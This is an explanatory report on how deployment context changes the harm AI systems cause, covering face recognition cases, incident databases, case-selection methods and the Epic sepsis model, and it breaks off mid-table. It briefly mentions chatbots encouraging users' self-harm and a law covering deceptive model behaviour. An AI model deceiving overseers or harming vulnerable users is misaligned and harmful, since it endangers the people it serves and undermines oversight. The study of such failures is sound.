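# How deployment context changes the harm AI systems cause, and how algorithmic failures are compared across sectors

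## What counts as an algorithmic failure, a harm and a deployment context

Hospitals, police forces, benefit agencies, taxi companies and chatbot makers use software to make decisions about people, or to guide the staff who make them. The software may be a large neural network or a one-line formula. It may estimate which patient is about to become seriously ill, whose face a camera caught, who was overpaid benefits or when a car should brake. An algorithmic failure is an event or pattern in which such a system, in actual use, does not do what its operators intended, or does damage while doing it.

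Developers usually test a system before release and summarise the result as an accuracy figure. That figure is a poor guide to harm, because using the same program can cause a nuisance in one place and lead to someone's imprisonment in another. Most of what researchers know about how harm varies with context comes from case studies, each examining one system in detail, in one place and over one period. These cases are hard to compare, partly because each sector describes failure differently. Doctors count missed diagnoses, road regulators count crashes, and courts ask whether an official had the power to act.

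### Errors and harms

An error is a wrong output, such as a false alarm, a missed case or a match to the wrong face. A harm is a setback to the interests of a person or group. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

An AI system can make an error without causing harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a chatbot that gives an incorrect answer no one relies on. The database is a public archive of reported harms involving AI, and its editors would normally leave such an answer out.

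An AI system can cause harm without making an error, as appears to have happened in Vienna. In March 2023 police photographed a man at a climate protest who had declined to identify himself, and later compared the photograph with a central database of more than 600,000 faces. The software appears to have found the right man, so a more accurate system would not have helped him. A criminal investigation followed, and ended when the authorities found no crime. According to *Austrian data protection authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition to be unlawful*, by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that brought his complaint, the authority ruled that the police had no valid legal basis for the comparison. They had relied on a provision written for fingerprint records. In News.at's *Einsatz von Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo rechtswidrig* (2026), the man describes a deterrent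 effect, saying that anyone who joins such a protest must now reckon with prosecution. The ruling was not yet final in July 2026, and the interior ministry had announced a challenge.

Another Austrian's case involved both an error and a harm. According to epicenter.works, face recognition software wrongly identified him as the head of a criminal gang. Prosecutors in Graz obtained an international warrant based on a supermarket surveillance video, and he spent about two months in a Serbian prison before anyone established that he was the wrong man.

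Some harms are easier to overlook than imprisonment. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms in them into five types: demeaning representation, unfair allocation of resources, worse service for some groups, harm between individuals (such as harassment) and damage to society. For example, a benefit agency that wrongly stops a payment causes allocative harm, which would not normally appear in an accident report.

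### Harms and wrongs

The Vienna ruling concerned lawfulness, which is separate from harm. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) draws on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between harming and wronging someone. Harming someone means setting back one of their interests, leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, while wronging someone means treating them unjustly. If software justifiably selects an employee for redundancy, the employee loses a livelihood, but nobody has acted unjustly. If a hiring algorithm rejects a candidate for belonging to a protected group, the employer has wronged the candidate, even if the candidate is no worse off because they had a better offer and would have turned the job down anyway.

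A British case comes close to a wrong of this second sort. South Wales Police tried out live face recognition at about 50 events between 2017 and 2019, scanning an estimated 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice. He was on no watchlist, and the software automatically deletes unmatched faces. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) describes the effect on him as "minor". The judges still held the use unlawful, because no clear guidance limited where officers could deploy the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. Unlawful conduct is not necessarily unjust, but most moral critics would recognise the complaint about unchecked police discretion.

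Feinberg's definition of harm is hard to apply because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, which nobody observes. When a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, the injury is plain, but whether the taxi service makes a city's streets more dangerous depends on how safely human drivers would have driven the same miles.

Diberardino and colleagues add that harm depends on circumstances. A diagnostic system that gives no reasons may not bother most patients, but a patient who has faced discrimination in health care may see the lack of explanation as further discrimination and stop following treatment. Some philosophers reject the general claim and see no reason to think that context determines whether an event harms someone at all. It seems much harder to deny that context affects how severe a harm is, and severity is what matters for comparing cases.

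### Incidents and hazards

Under the AI Incident Database's current definition, an incident is an event of alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". The harm is "alleged" because the editors record what public sources report and do not rule on every fact. To decide whether a system is implicated, they apply a but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause or have malfunctioned. A deepfake used in a scam qualifies even if the tool that produced it worked as designed.

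If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count the event as a near harm because something outside the system prevented the injury. They usually do not count it as one if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not done so, such as a security hole that no attacker has used. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event that results in actual harm and a hazard as anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. The robot that a worker switched off is therefore an incident to the database's editors and a hazard to the OECD. Safety engineers include the system's surroundings in the definition. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a hazard as a system state that can lead to loss in combination with specific environmental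 conditions. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that aviation calls a cockpit fire an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them.

Laws also differ on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that the EU's AI Act ties a "serious incident" to harm that has already occurred, while California's law on frontier models also covers certain deceptive behaviour by a model that only raises the risk of catastrophe. Registers that use different definitions can therefore record different numbers of incidents from the same events.

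### The five parts of a deployment context

The deployment context is what surrounds a system in use. To compare cases, it helps to break it into five parts: the population, the setting, the human procedures, the powers of the organisation and the routes of appeal. European law already takes some account of context, since the AI Act includes "the specific context and conditions of use" in a system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 3*).

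Deployment context includes the population on whom an organisation uses the system, and in particular the base rate, meaning how common the condition is in that population. Two other figures describe the test itself. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. A nurse or police officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and it changes with the base rate even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

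*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, in which a rapid coronavirus test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Here are the rounded counts for 10,000 people when infection is rare and when it is common.

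| | 5 people infected | 1,000 people infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive result | 4 | 800 |
| Infected, negative result | 1 | 200 |
| Not infected, positive result | 200 | 180 |
| Not infected, negative result | 9,795 | 8,820 |
| Positive predictive value | 4 of 204 (2.0%) | 800 of 980 (81.6%) |

The test is the same in both columns. When the infection is rare, false alarms from the thousands of healthy people outnumber the few true cases. Real systems can do worse than this arithmetic suggests, because sensitivity and specificity may also change from one population to another. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* acknowledges this complication but sets it aside.

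Most systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which the system raises an alert or returns a match. A stricter threshold raises specificity but lowers sensitivity, so it reduces false alarms and misses more real cases (see *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*). Suppose, with invented figures, that a stricter reading of the rapid test raised specificity to 99.9% and cut sensitivity to 60%. Among the 10,000 people with five infections, false alarms would fall from 200 to 10, but the test would miss two infected people instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed infection and a false alarm each cause, and neither harm is a property of the test.

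Deployment context also includes what the organisation does with the output. In South Wales, an alert led a police officer to look at two images and decide whether to approach someone. In the Graz case, a mistaken identification led to an international arrest warrant.

How far staff rely on the output also matters, because a reviewer who always agrees with the system cannot catch its errors. Reviewers may also misread a result even when they have the relevant numbers. In an earlier study that Hefter and colleagues cite, 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed to work out what a positive result meant in a breast cancer problem. Their own survey gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The sample was small and the tasks were on paper, so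 the result is a poor guide to behaviour on a ward, but it does suggest that many professionals will read an alert as stronger evidence than it is. EU guidelines on police face recognition also treat a human in the loop as an insufficient safeguard, because humans are prone to bias and error too, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*.

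The last part is whether the affected person can contest the result, and how soon. People cannot challenge a decision that they do not know a machine has influenced. The Vienna protester learned of the face search only because he used his legal right to ask what data the police held on him. A slow remedy also adds to the harm when the person is already in a cell.

### A simple model of harm

These parts fit into a short piece of arithmetic:

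harm per use = chance of error × chance that someone acts on the error × severity once they do

total harm = harm per use × number of uses

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The model splits that probability into the probability that the software makes an error and the probability that people or institutions act on it. The first depends on the base rate and the threshold, and the second depends on the organisation's procedures and how much staff rely on the software. Severity depends on the action taken and how quickly the affected person can undo it. When the software misses a case, acting on the error means withholding help that a correct alert would have prompted.

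In this example, which uses invented numbers, a face-matching program makes an error in 1 use out of 1,000, and severity is the time lost. On a phone, an error means the program fails to recognise the owner. The phone stays locked every time this happens, so the second factor is 1, and the owner spends 10 seconds typing a passcode. Harm per use is 1/1,000 × 1 × 10 seconds, or one hundredth of a second.

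A police force now uses the program to look for suspects, and an error means a match to the wrong person. Officers discard nine out of ten wrong matches and make an arrest on the tenth. That person spends 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours, in custody. The error rate is still 1 in 1,000, so harm per use is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 100,000 seconds, or 10 seconds. Each police search therefore does a thousand times as much harm as each unlocking, even though officers check the program's matches and nobody checks them on the phone.

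Total harm can rank the two systems the other way. At 100 million unlockings a day, phone owners together lose about 278 hours. At 1,000 searches a day, the police wrongly arrest one person every ten days, an average loss of under three hours a day. Few people would call the phones the bigger problem, because their total is made up of 100,000 people losing ten seconds each, while the police total falls on one person at a time, who may also lose a job. Comparisons therefore need to report the harm per use and the number of people who share the harm alongside the total.

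The number of uses is a measure of exposure, or how often people could be harmed. Harm divided by exposure is the harm rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw incident count mixes the harm rate with the scale of deployment and people's readiness to report. If the imaginary police force doubled its searches, wrongful arrests would double without the software getting worse.

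The example understates the risk of a false match in a police search. A phone compares the face in front of it only with its owner's, while a police search compares one face with everyone in a database. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, and the comparisons were independent, a search through 600,000 strangers would still produce at least one false match about 45% of the time. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per comparison or per search.

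The model also leaves out harm that doesn't result from an error, so it would give the Vienna search a score of zero, and it has no term for a wrong that leaves nobody worse off. Both cases require a separate judgement about whether using the system was legitimate.

In real cases, investigators seldom have all of these numbers, and often they have none until something has gone badly wrong. How do they find failures, choose which ones to study, and compare failures in a hospital with failures in a taxi fleet? Does the deployment context change the harm, and by how much, or does most of the harm come from the software? What would an organisation have to keep measuring to notice that a system in use has started to cause harm?

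## How failures enter the public record and how cases are chosen from it

Researchers looking for AI failures to study usually begin with public collections of news reports. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which has human editors write its records, and the OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both have grown fast. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

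These totals depend on how much harm AI does, and also on who noticed a harm, who wrote about it and who passed the article on. The same chance differences in attention influence which failures researchers study in detail.

### How the main collections work

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a report, usually a news article but possibly a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. An editor then asks five questions from the guide by Atherton and McGregor: was there a specific event, can the editor identify an AI system, did the system help cause the event, was there harm or credible near harm, and is the evidence adequate? A chatbot outage normally does not qualify, because inconvenience is not enough to count as harm. If a company's AI project exposes employees' data through an ordinary mistake in access settings, the event does not qualify either, because the AI system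 did not help cause it.

Editors attach all reports about one event to a single record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, they add the regulator's notice to the existing record. This stops a famous event from being counted many times, but it also means that a record may represent one victim or thousands. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 records that editors added between May and July 2026. One covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom the platform's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Another covers a single delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago.

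It is often hard to say where one event ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, and the damage to families went on long after the accusations. The same events could produce vastly different Dutch totals, depending on whether editors treat the whole affair as one incident or each family's experience as a separate one.

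The reports also come mostly from a small group of people, even though the submission form is public. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the database had received by the time they wrote in 2026. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across.

An editor's interest in a topic can also change the totals. At least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Totals for past years also keep changing because some records are added very late. An alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 entered the database about five years afterwards. New records are arriving faster than they did a year ago. Atherton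 reports that editors added 108 between November 2025 and January 2026, and by mid-November 2026 the numbering on the AI Incident Database front page had reached 1828.

The OECD's monitor sorts the news automatically. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, a small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar summaries in the collection, and a model checks whether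 any of them describes the same event.

By mid-September 2026, the OECD's incident monitor listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from the monitor's method. It gathers articles for only four days after an event, so a lawsuit or long feature that appears months later is likely to become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so part of the growth in entries may come from journalists writing more about AI.

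The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label each record in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. It adds no events of its own. MIT reports that, by these labels, about half of the incidents were intentional and malicious actors such as scammers account for the largest category. Researchers can use the labels to sort through more than a thousand records in minutes, but the severity ratings are not very reliable.

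For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as closely as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard, and ten incidents are a very small sample. Anyone who uses such ratings to select the most severe cases will be choosing partly at random.

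### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to a database as a funnel with six filters:

- Detection: someone notices the harm.
- Attribution: someone recognises that AI played a part in it.
- Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
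- Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

A pedestrian injured by a driverless car knows that a collision happened and has little doubt that software played a role. Other harms are harder to detect, as the Vienna protester's case showed, or harder to attribute, because a person whose benefit stops may blame a clerk rather than software.

The organisations that know most about a failure have reasons not to disclose it. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's written account of a harm can be used as evidence against it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but says that after eight years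 this has not happened as intended. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the few laws that require companies to report AI incidents to the authorities do not require anyone to publish the reports.

Organisations seem to know of many more incidents than the public does. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2025, and half of those reported between three and five. At that rate, 800 out of 10,000 companies would have an incident in a year, more than twice the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025. The survey's respondents may be unusually heavy users of AI, so this is only an indication of scale.

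Incident databases are more likely to include events that are covered widely or in the English-language press. They also exclude harms that are not specific events. If a study finds that a lender's software overcharges people in certain districts but names no particular cases, editors would normally file it as an "issue", which does not count towards the incident total.

Each filter applies only to the harms that got through the earlier ones, so the pass rates multiply. The table uses invented rates to follow 10,000 injuries from robotaxis and 10,000 unfair loan refusals by a credit-scoring model through the filters.

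| Filter | Robotaxi injuries that pass | Number left | Unfair refusals that pass | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 9,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Recording | 100% | 9,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Disclosure | 80% | 7,200 | 10% | 50 |
| Capture | 75% | 5,400 | 40% | 20 |
| Scope | 100% | 5,400 | 50% | 10 |

The two harms are equally common, but someone who counted database entries would think the injuries were 540 times as common. Even if each of the six filters let through 80% of harms, only 26% would reach the database.

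Mengesha and colleagues judge that harms are most likely to enter the public record when they are sudden, dramatic and obviously connected with AI, and when the victims are English-speaking individuals with the means to make themselves heard. Their examples are a chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media and a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. They consider bias revealed by a lawsuit moderately likely to be recorded. Slow, widely shared harms to poor or remote communities are unlikely to be recorded, in their view, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

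Some of what the databases miss may turn up on social media. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that it classed as concerning AI harms. These included complaints that seldom make the news, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. The researchers deliberately included worries as well as experiences, and about 30% of the model's selections in a hand-checked sample did not belong, so the figure is not a count of harms. Reddit users are also disproportionately young, male and American, so searching their posts fills some gaps in news coverage but introduces others.

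Comparing the number of entries for different types of harm is therefore close to meaningless. Comparing the same type of harm across two years is safer, because if the same share of cases reaches the database each year, entries rise and fall in proportion to cases. But if journalists became interested in credit scoring and the disclosure rate in the table rose from 10% to 20%, the database would show 20 unfair refusals instead of 10, even though lenders' behaviour had not changed.

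### Choosing which cases to study

The records in a database are short, often a title and a paragraph of about 500 characters. To learn why a failure did so much damage, a researcher has to collect documents, interview people and reconstruct events, which takes too long to do for more than a few cases. A few cases drawn at random can easily be unrepresentative, and five records from the AI Incident Database, for example, might all be deepfake scams.

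Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades because they also study small numbers of rare events, such as revolutions. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Jason Seawright and John Gerring, 2008) recommends choosing cases deliberately to suit the study's purpose and describes seven ways to do it. The table applies them to an imaginary group of 100 hospitals that use the same warning software. In this group, hospitals whose nurses ignore more alerts tend to miss more sick patients.

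| Technique | Which hospitals to choose | What they are good for |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | One that fits the general pattern closely | Finding out how ignored alerts lead to missed patients |
| Diverse | Several, with low, middling and high rates of ignored alerts | Covering the full range of conditions |
| Extreme | The one that missed the most patients | Getting ideas about possible causes |
| Deviant | One whose nurses ignore most alerts but which misses few patients | Discovering a cause that the pattern leaves out |
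| Influential | One whose removal would noticeably change the pattern | Checking whether the pattern depends on an oddity or a recording error |
| Most similar | Two that are alike except that one has far more ignored alerts | Isolating the effect of one difference |
| Most different | Two that differ in almost everything except that both ignore alerts and miss patients | Looking for a shared cause and ruling out others |

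Most techniques for choosing cases require information about the whole group. For example, researchers can't call one hospital typical or deviant without figures from the others. Incident databases contain almost nothing about deployments that went well, so they are best suited to choosing extreme cases. To use any of the other techniques, researchers need a second source, such as hospital records or mileage data, that also covers uncommon and uneventful deployments.

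### The trouble with studying only failures

A researcher who works from an incident database studies only cases in which harm occurred, which is called selecting on the outcome. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) explains how this can mislead, using economic growth as one example. Some scholars who studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan saw that their governments had repressed trade unions and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at a much larger set of developing countries, including slow growers, the relationship nearly disappeared.

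The same mistake is easy to make with software. Suppose 200 benefit agencies automate their decisions and 20 of them wrongly demand money from thousands of people. An investigator studies those 20 and finds that all of them bought their software from an outside supplier, and that in 15 of them no official checked the software's decisions before letters went out. Buying from a supplier looks like the better explanation because all 20 agencies did it. These invented figures show what happens when the investigator adds the other 180 agencies.

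| | Among the 20 failures | Among the 180 others | Failure rate with this feature | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier | 20 (100%) | 180 (100%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | No such agencies |
| No official checks decisions | 15 (75%) | 45 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 5 of 140 (3.6%) |

All the agencies, successful or not, used outside suppliers, so this cannot explain why only some failed. Agencies that write their own software might do better or worse, but there are none to compare. Agencies without a check failed seven times as often as those with one, although the missing check had looked like the weaker explanation. This does not prove that the check prevented failures, because agencies that skip checks may also be short of money or trained staff.

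Geddes's criticism applies to inferences from what failures have in common. A detailed case study of a failure can still be useful because it can rely on a different kind of evidence. Suppose that police arrest the wrong person after a face search. Emails, search logs and witness statements may show that an analyst sent a detective one photograph, that the detective treated it as an identification, and that nobody checked the suspect's alibi. Testing an explanation against evidence for each step is called process tracing. It can establish how the arrest came about without information on successful searches, but it cannot show how often searches go wrong.

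A single failure can also refute a claim that something is impossible. If a police force says that no false match can lead to an arrest because an officer reviews every match, one such arrest proves it wrong. In the benefits example, five agencies failed even though officials checked the decisions. Those five cases show that checking does not always prevent failure, but they do not show that it is useless, and the full table suggests that it helps a good deal.

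### Choosing cases in which nothing went wrong

To find out what separates failures from successes, a researcher needs negative cases, in which the harm could have happened but did not. But there are far too many places where no harm happened, including places where it could not have. For example, a village with no cameras has never had a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition, so studying it would teach a researcher nothing about the technology.

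In *The Possibility Principle*, James Mahoney and Gary Goertz (2004) propose choosing only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. They use two tests to apply this rule. A case is relevant if at least one factor that makes the outcome more likely is present. It is irrelevant if any factor that rules out the outcome is present, even if it passes the first test.

A police force that searches for suspects with face recognition but has never arrested the wrong person as a result passes both tests, so it would make a good comparison with one that has made such an arrest. The village fails the first test. A force that uses the same software only to identify dead bodies passes the first test, because false matches can occur, but fails the second, because nobody can arrest the person in the photograph.

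The rule depends on having some prior idea of what causes the harm, so a researcher with the wrong theory might throw out the most informative case. The rule also requires records of uneventful use, which an incident database does not collect. The near harms in the AI Incident Database are the closest it has to such records, but somebody still found them alarming enough to report. Better sources include hospital studies that follow every patient, whether or not the software raised an alert, and the mileage figures of taxi companies. The South Wales police trials also produced evidence about both uneventful and contested searches.

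### Five cases and what they can show

Five well-documented cases, from hospitals, policing, public benefits, driverless taxis and consumer chatbots, are useful for studying how context changes harm. In each case, some feature of the software or its task stays roughly the same while the setting varies. The cases also differ in who or what turns an error into a harm, the second factor in the simple model of harm.

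| Case | What stays roughly constant | What varies | Who or what acts on an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | The prediction model | Hospitals, patients, alert thresholds and staff routines | Nurses and doctors |
| Face recognition in police searches | The task of finding one face among many | Photographs, databases and the checks before an arrest | Police officers |
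| Benefit decisions in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan | The task of finding overpayments or fraud, and the state's power to reclaim money | Countries, laws and types of software | Benefit agencies, sometimes with little human review |
| Driverless taxis | The driving software of a given fleet | City streets, freeways and other road conditions | The car |
| Chatbots and users at risk of self-harm | The product that everyone uses | The user's state of mind and the conversation | The user |

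The sepsis model comes closest to a most-similar comparison. Many hospitals have used it, so differences in results are more likely to come from the hospitals than if each had its own software. The match is imperfect because developers update their models and hospitals adjust the settings. Driverless taxis allow a similar comparison between types of road, and because companies record the miles driven, researchers can calculate harm per mile with uneventful trips included.

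Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have different laws and used different kinds of software to administer benefits, but agencies in all three wrongly accused people of owing money or committing fraud. This most-different comparison can suggest what the three cases had in common. It also clearly selects cases on the outcome, so it needs at least some evidence about agencies that automated similar decisions without a scandal.

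Wrongful arrests are extreme outcomes of police searches, and the total number of searches is often unknown. These arrests therefore show how a false match can put someone in jail, but are poor evidence of how often this happens. The best-known chatbot cases are also extreme, though company usage figures allow a rough estimate of harm per use. Chatbots are a useful case mainly because their output reaches the person it may hurt without first going through a nurse, officer or agency.

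The whole set is biased toward famous cases. Mengesha and colleagues give two examples of the harms most likely to reach a database, one involving a chatbot and the other a driverless car, and both technologies are among the five. The other three became prominent because courts, journalists or academic researchers had the documents and the time to investigate. All five also draw mainly on wealthy countries, where a victim has some chance of finding a lawyer or a reporter. They can show what happens when an appeal comes too late, but they offer little evidence about places where people cannot appeal at all.

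This selection probably makes context look more important than it is. When software makes the same errors everywhere, the public learns about the places where those errors did the most damage, not the places where staff caught them. The hospital and taxi data can partly correct for this because they include uneventful use, but the data from the benefits and police cases can correct for it much less.

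The set also leaves out deliberate misuse, which makes up about half of the AI Incident Database by MIT's labels. In a voice-cloning scam, the damage depends largely on the aims and skill of the scammer, who intends the harm, so studying it would reveal little about how hospitals or police forces harm people they mean to treat fairly. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes is missing only because a case study needs documents, and there may be none about such a model.

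## One sepsis prediction model in many hospitals

Sepsis is hard to recognise early because its first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths. Hundreds of American hospitals, with very different patients, use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that recalculates every patient's risk several times an hour.

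### How the model works and how alerts reach staff

Epic Systems sells electronic medical records software that includes a sepsis prediction model. Its chief executive has said the company's software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). About every 15 minutes, the model combines data from the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results, into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

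Each hospital decides which score triggers an alert and who receives it. In two public emergency departments in Houston, a warning interrupts any doctor or nurse who opens the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more, but nobody sees it until someone opens the chart (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Some hospitals also alert pharmacists, and many let staff mute a patient's alerts for a few hours.

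Epic released version 1 in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. Every hospital uses the same weights. Version 2, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Epic supplies the design and the list of inputs, and a hospital can retrain the model on its own past patients. Dutta's team in Massachusetts retrained it on about 250,000 hospital visits and stays.

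### Version 1: the same formula everywhere

Researchers usually summarise the performance of a model like this with its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Because the AUROC does not depend on the alert threshold, researchers can use it to compare hospitals that set different thresholds. For the same reason, it does not show how often an alert is right.

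Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. Outside researchers then validated the model externally, testing it on patients from places that had no part in developing it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and gives an AUROC of 0.63. With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis.

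The gap arose partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician ordered treatment or tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but gave the model credit for finding cases doctors had already found. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

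Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis. A later Michigan study used only the scores from before treatment began. Dutta and colleagues report that the model's AUROC then fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than chance.

The model's performance at a single hospital might be unusual. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared its performance at nine hospitals, using data from more than 800,000 visits and stays between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One likely reason is that sepsis is harder to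 distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for each hospital. In the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. In the two with the least sepsis, 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. The pattern has exceptions, such as a hospital where 6.5% of patients had sepsis and the AUROC was only 0.60. All nine hospitals used the same formula, so the differences must come from the patients, how staff treated them or how staff recorded their data.

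The setting can also change within one hospital. Sepsis alerts jumped across 24 hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021).

Patel and colleagues combined 11 sets of results for version 1 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. They estimated heterogeneity at 99.7%, meaning that nearly all the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance. With tens of thousands of patients at each site, chance variation is tiny, so even modest real differences would produce a percentage near 100. The range, from 0.54 to 0.72, is a better guide to how much hospitals differ. Nine of the 11 results come from the study by Lyons and colleagues and the other two from Michigan, so the average is less representative than it looks.

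Epic replied that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and pointed to an independent test at four health systems.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that test in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 visits and stays between August 2023 and March 2025, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large specialist hospital. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who have little money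 or no insurance.

All four sites tuned version 2 to their own patients before switching it on. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and counted each patient once, however many alerts the model raised.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
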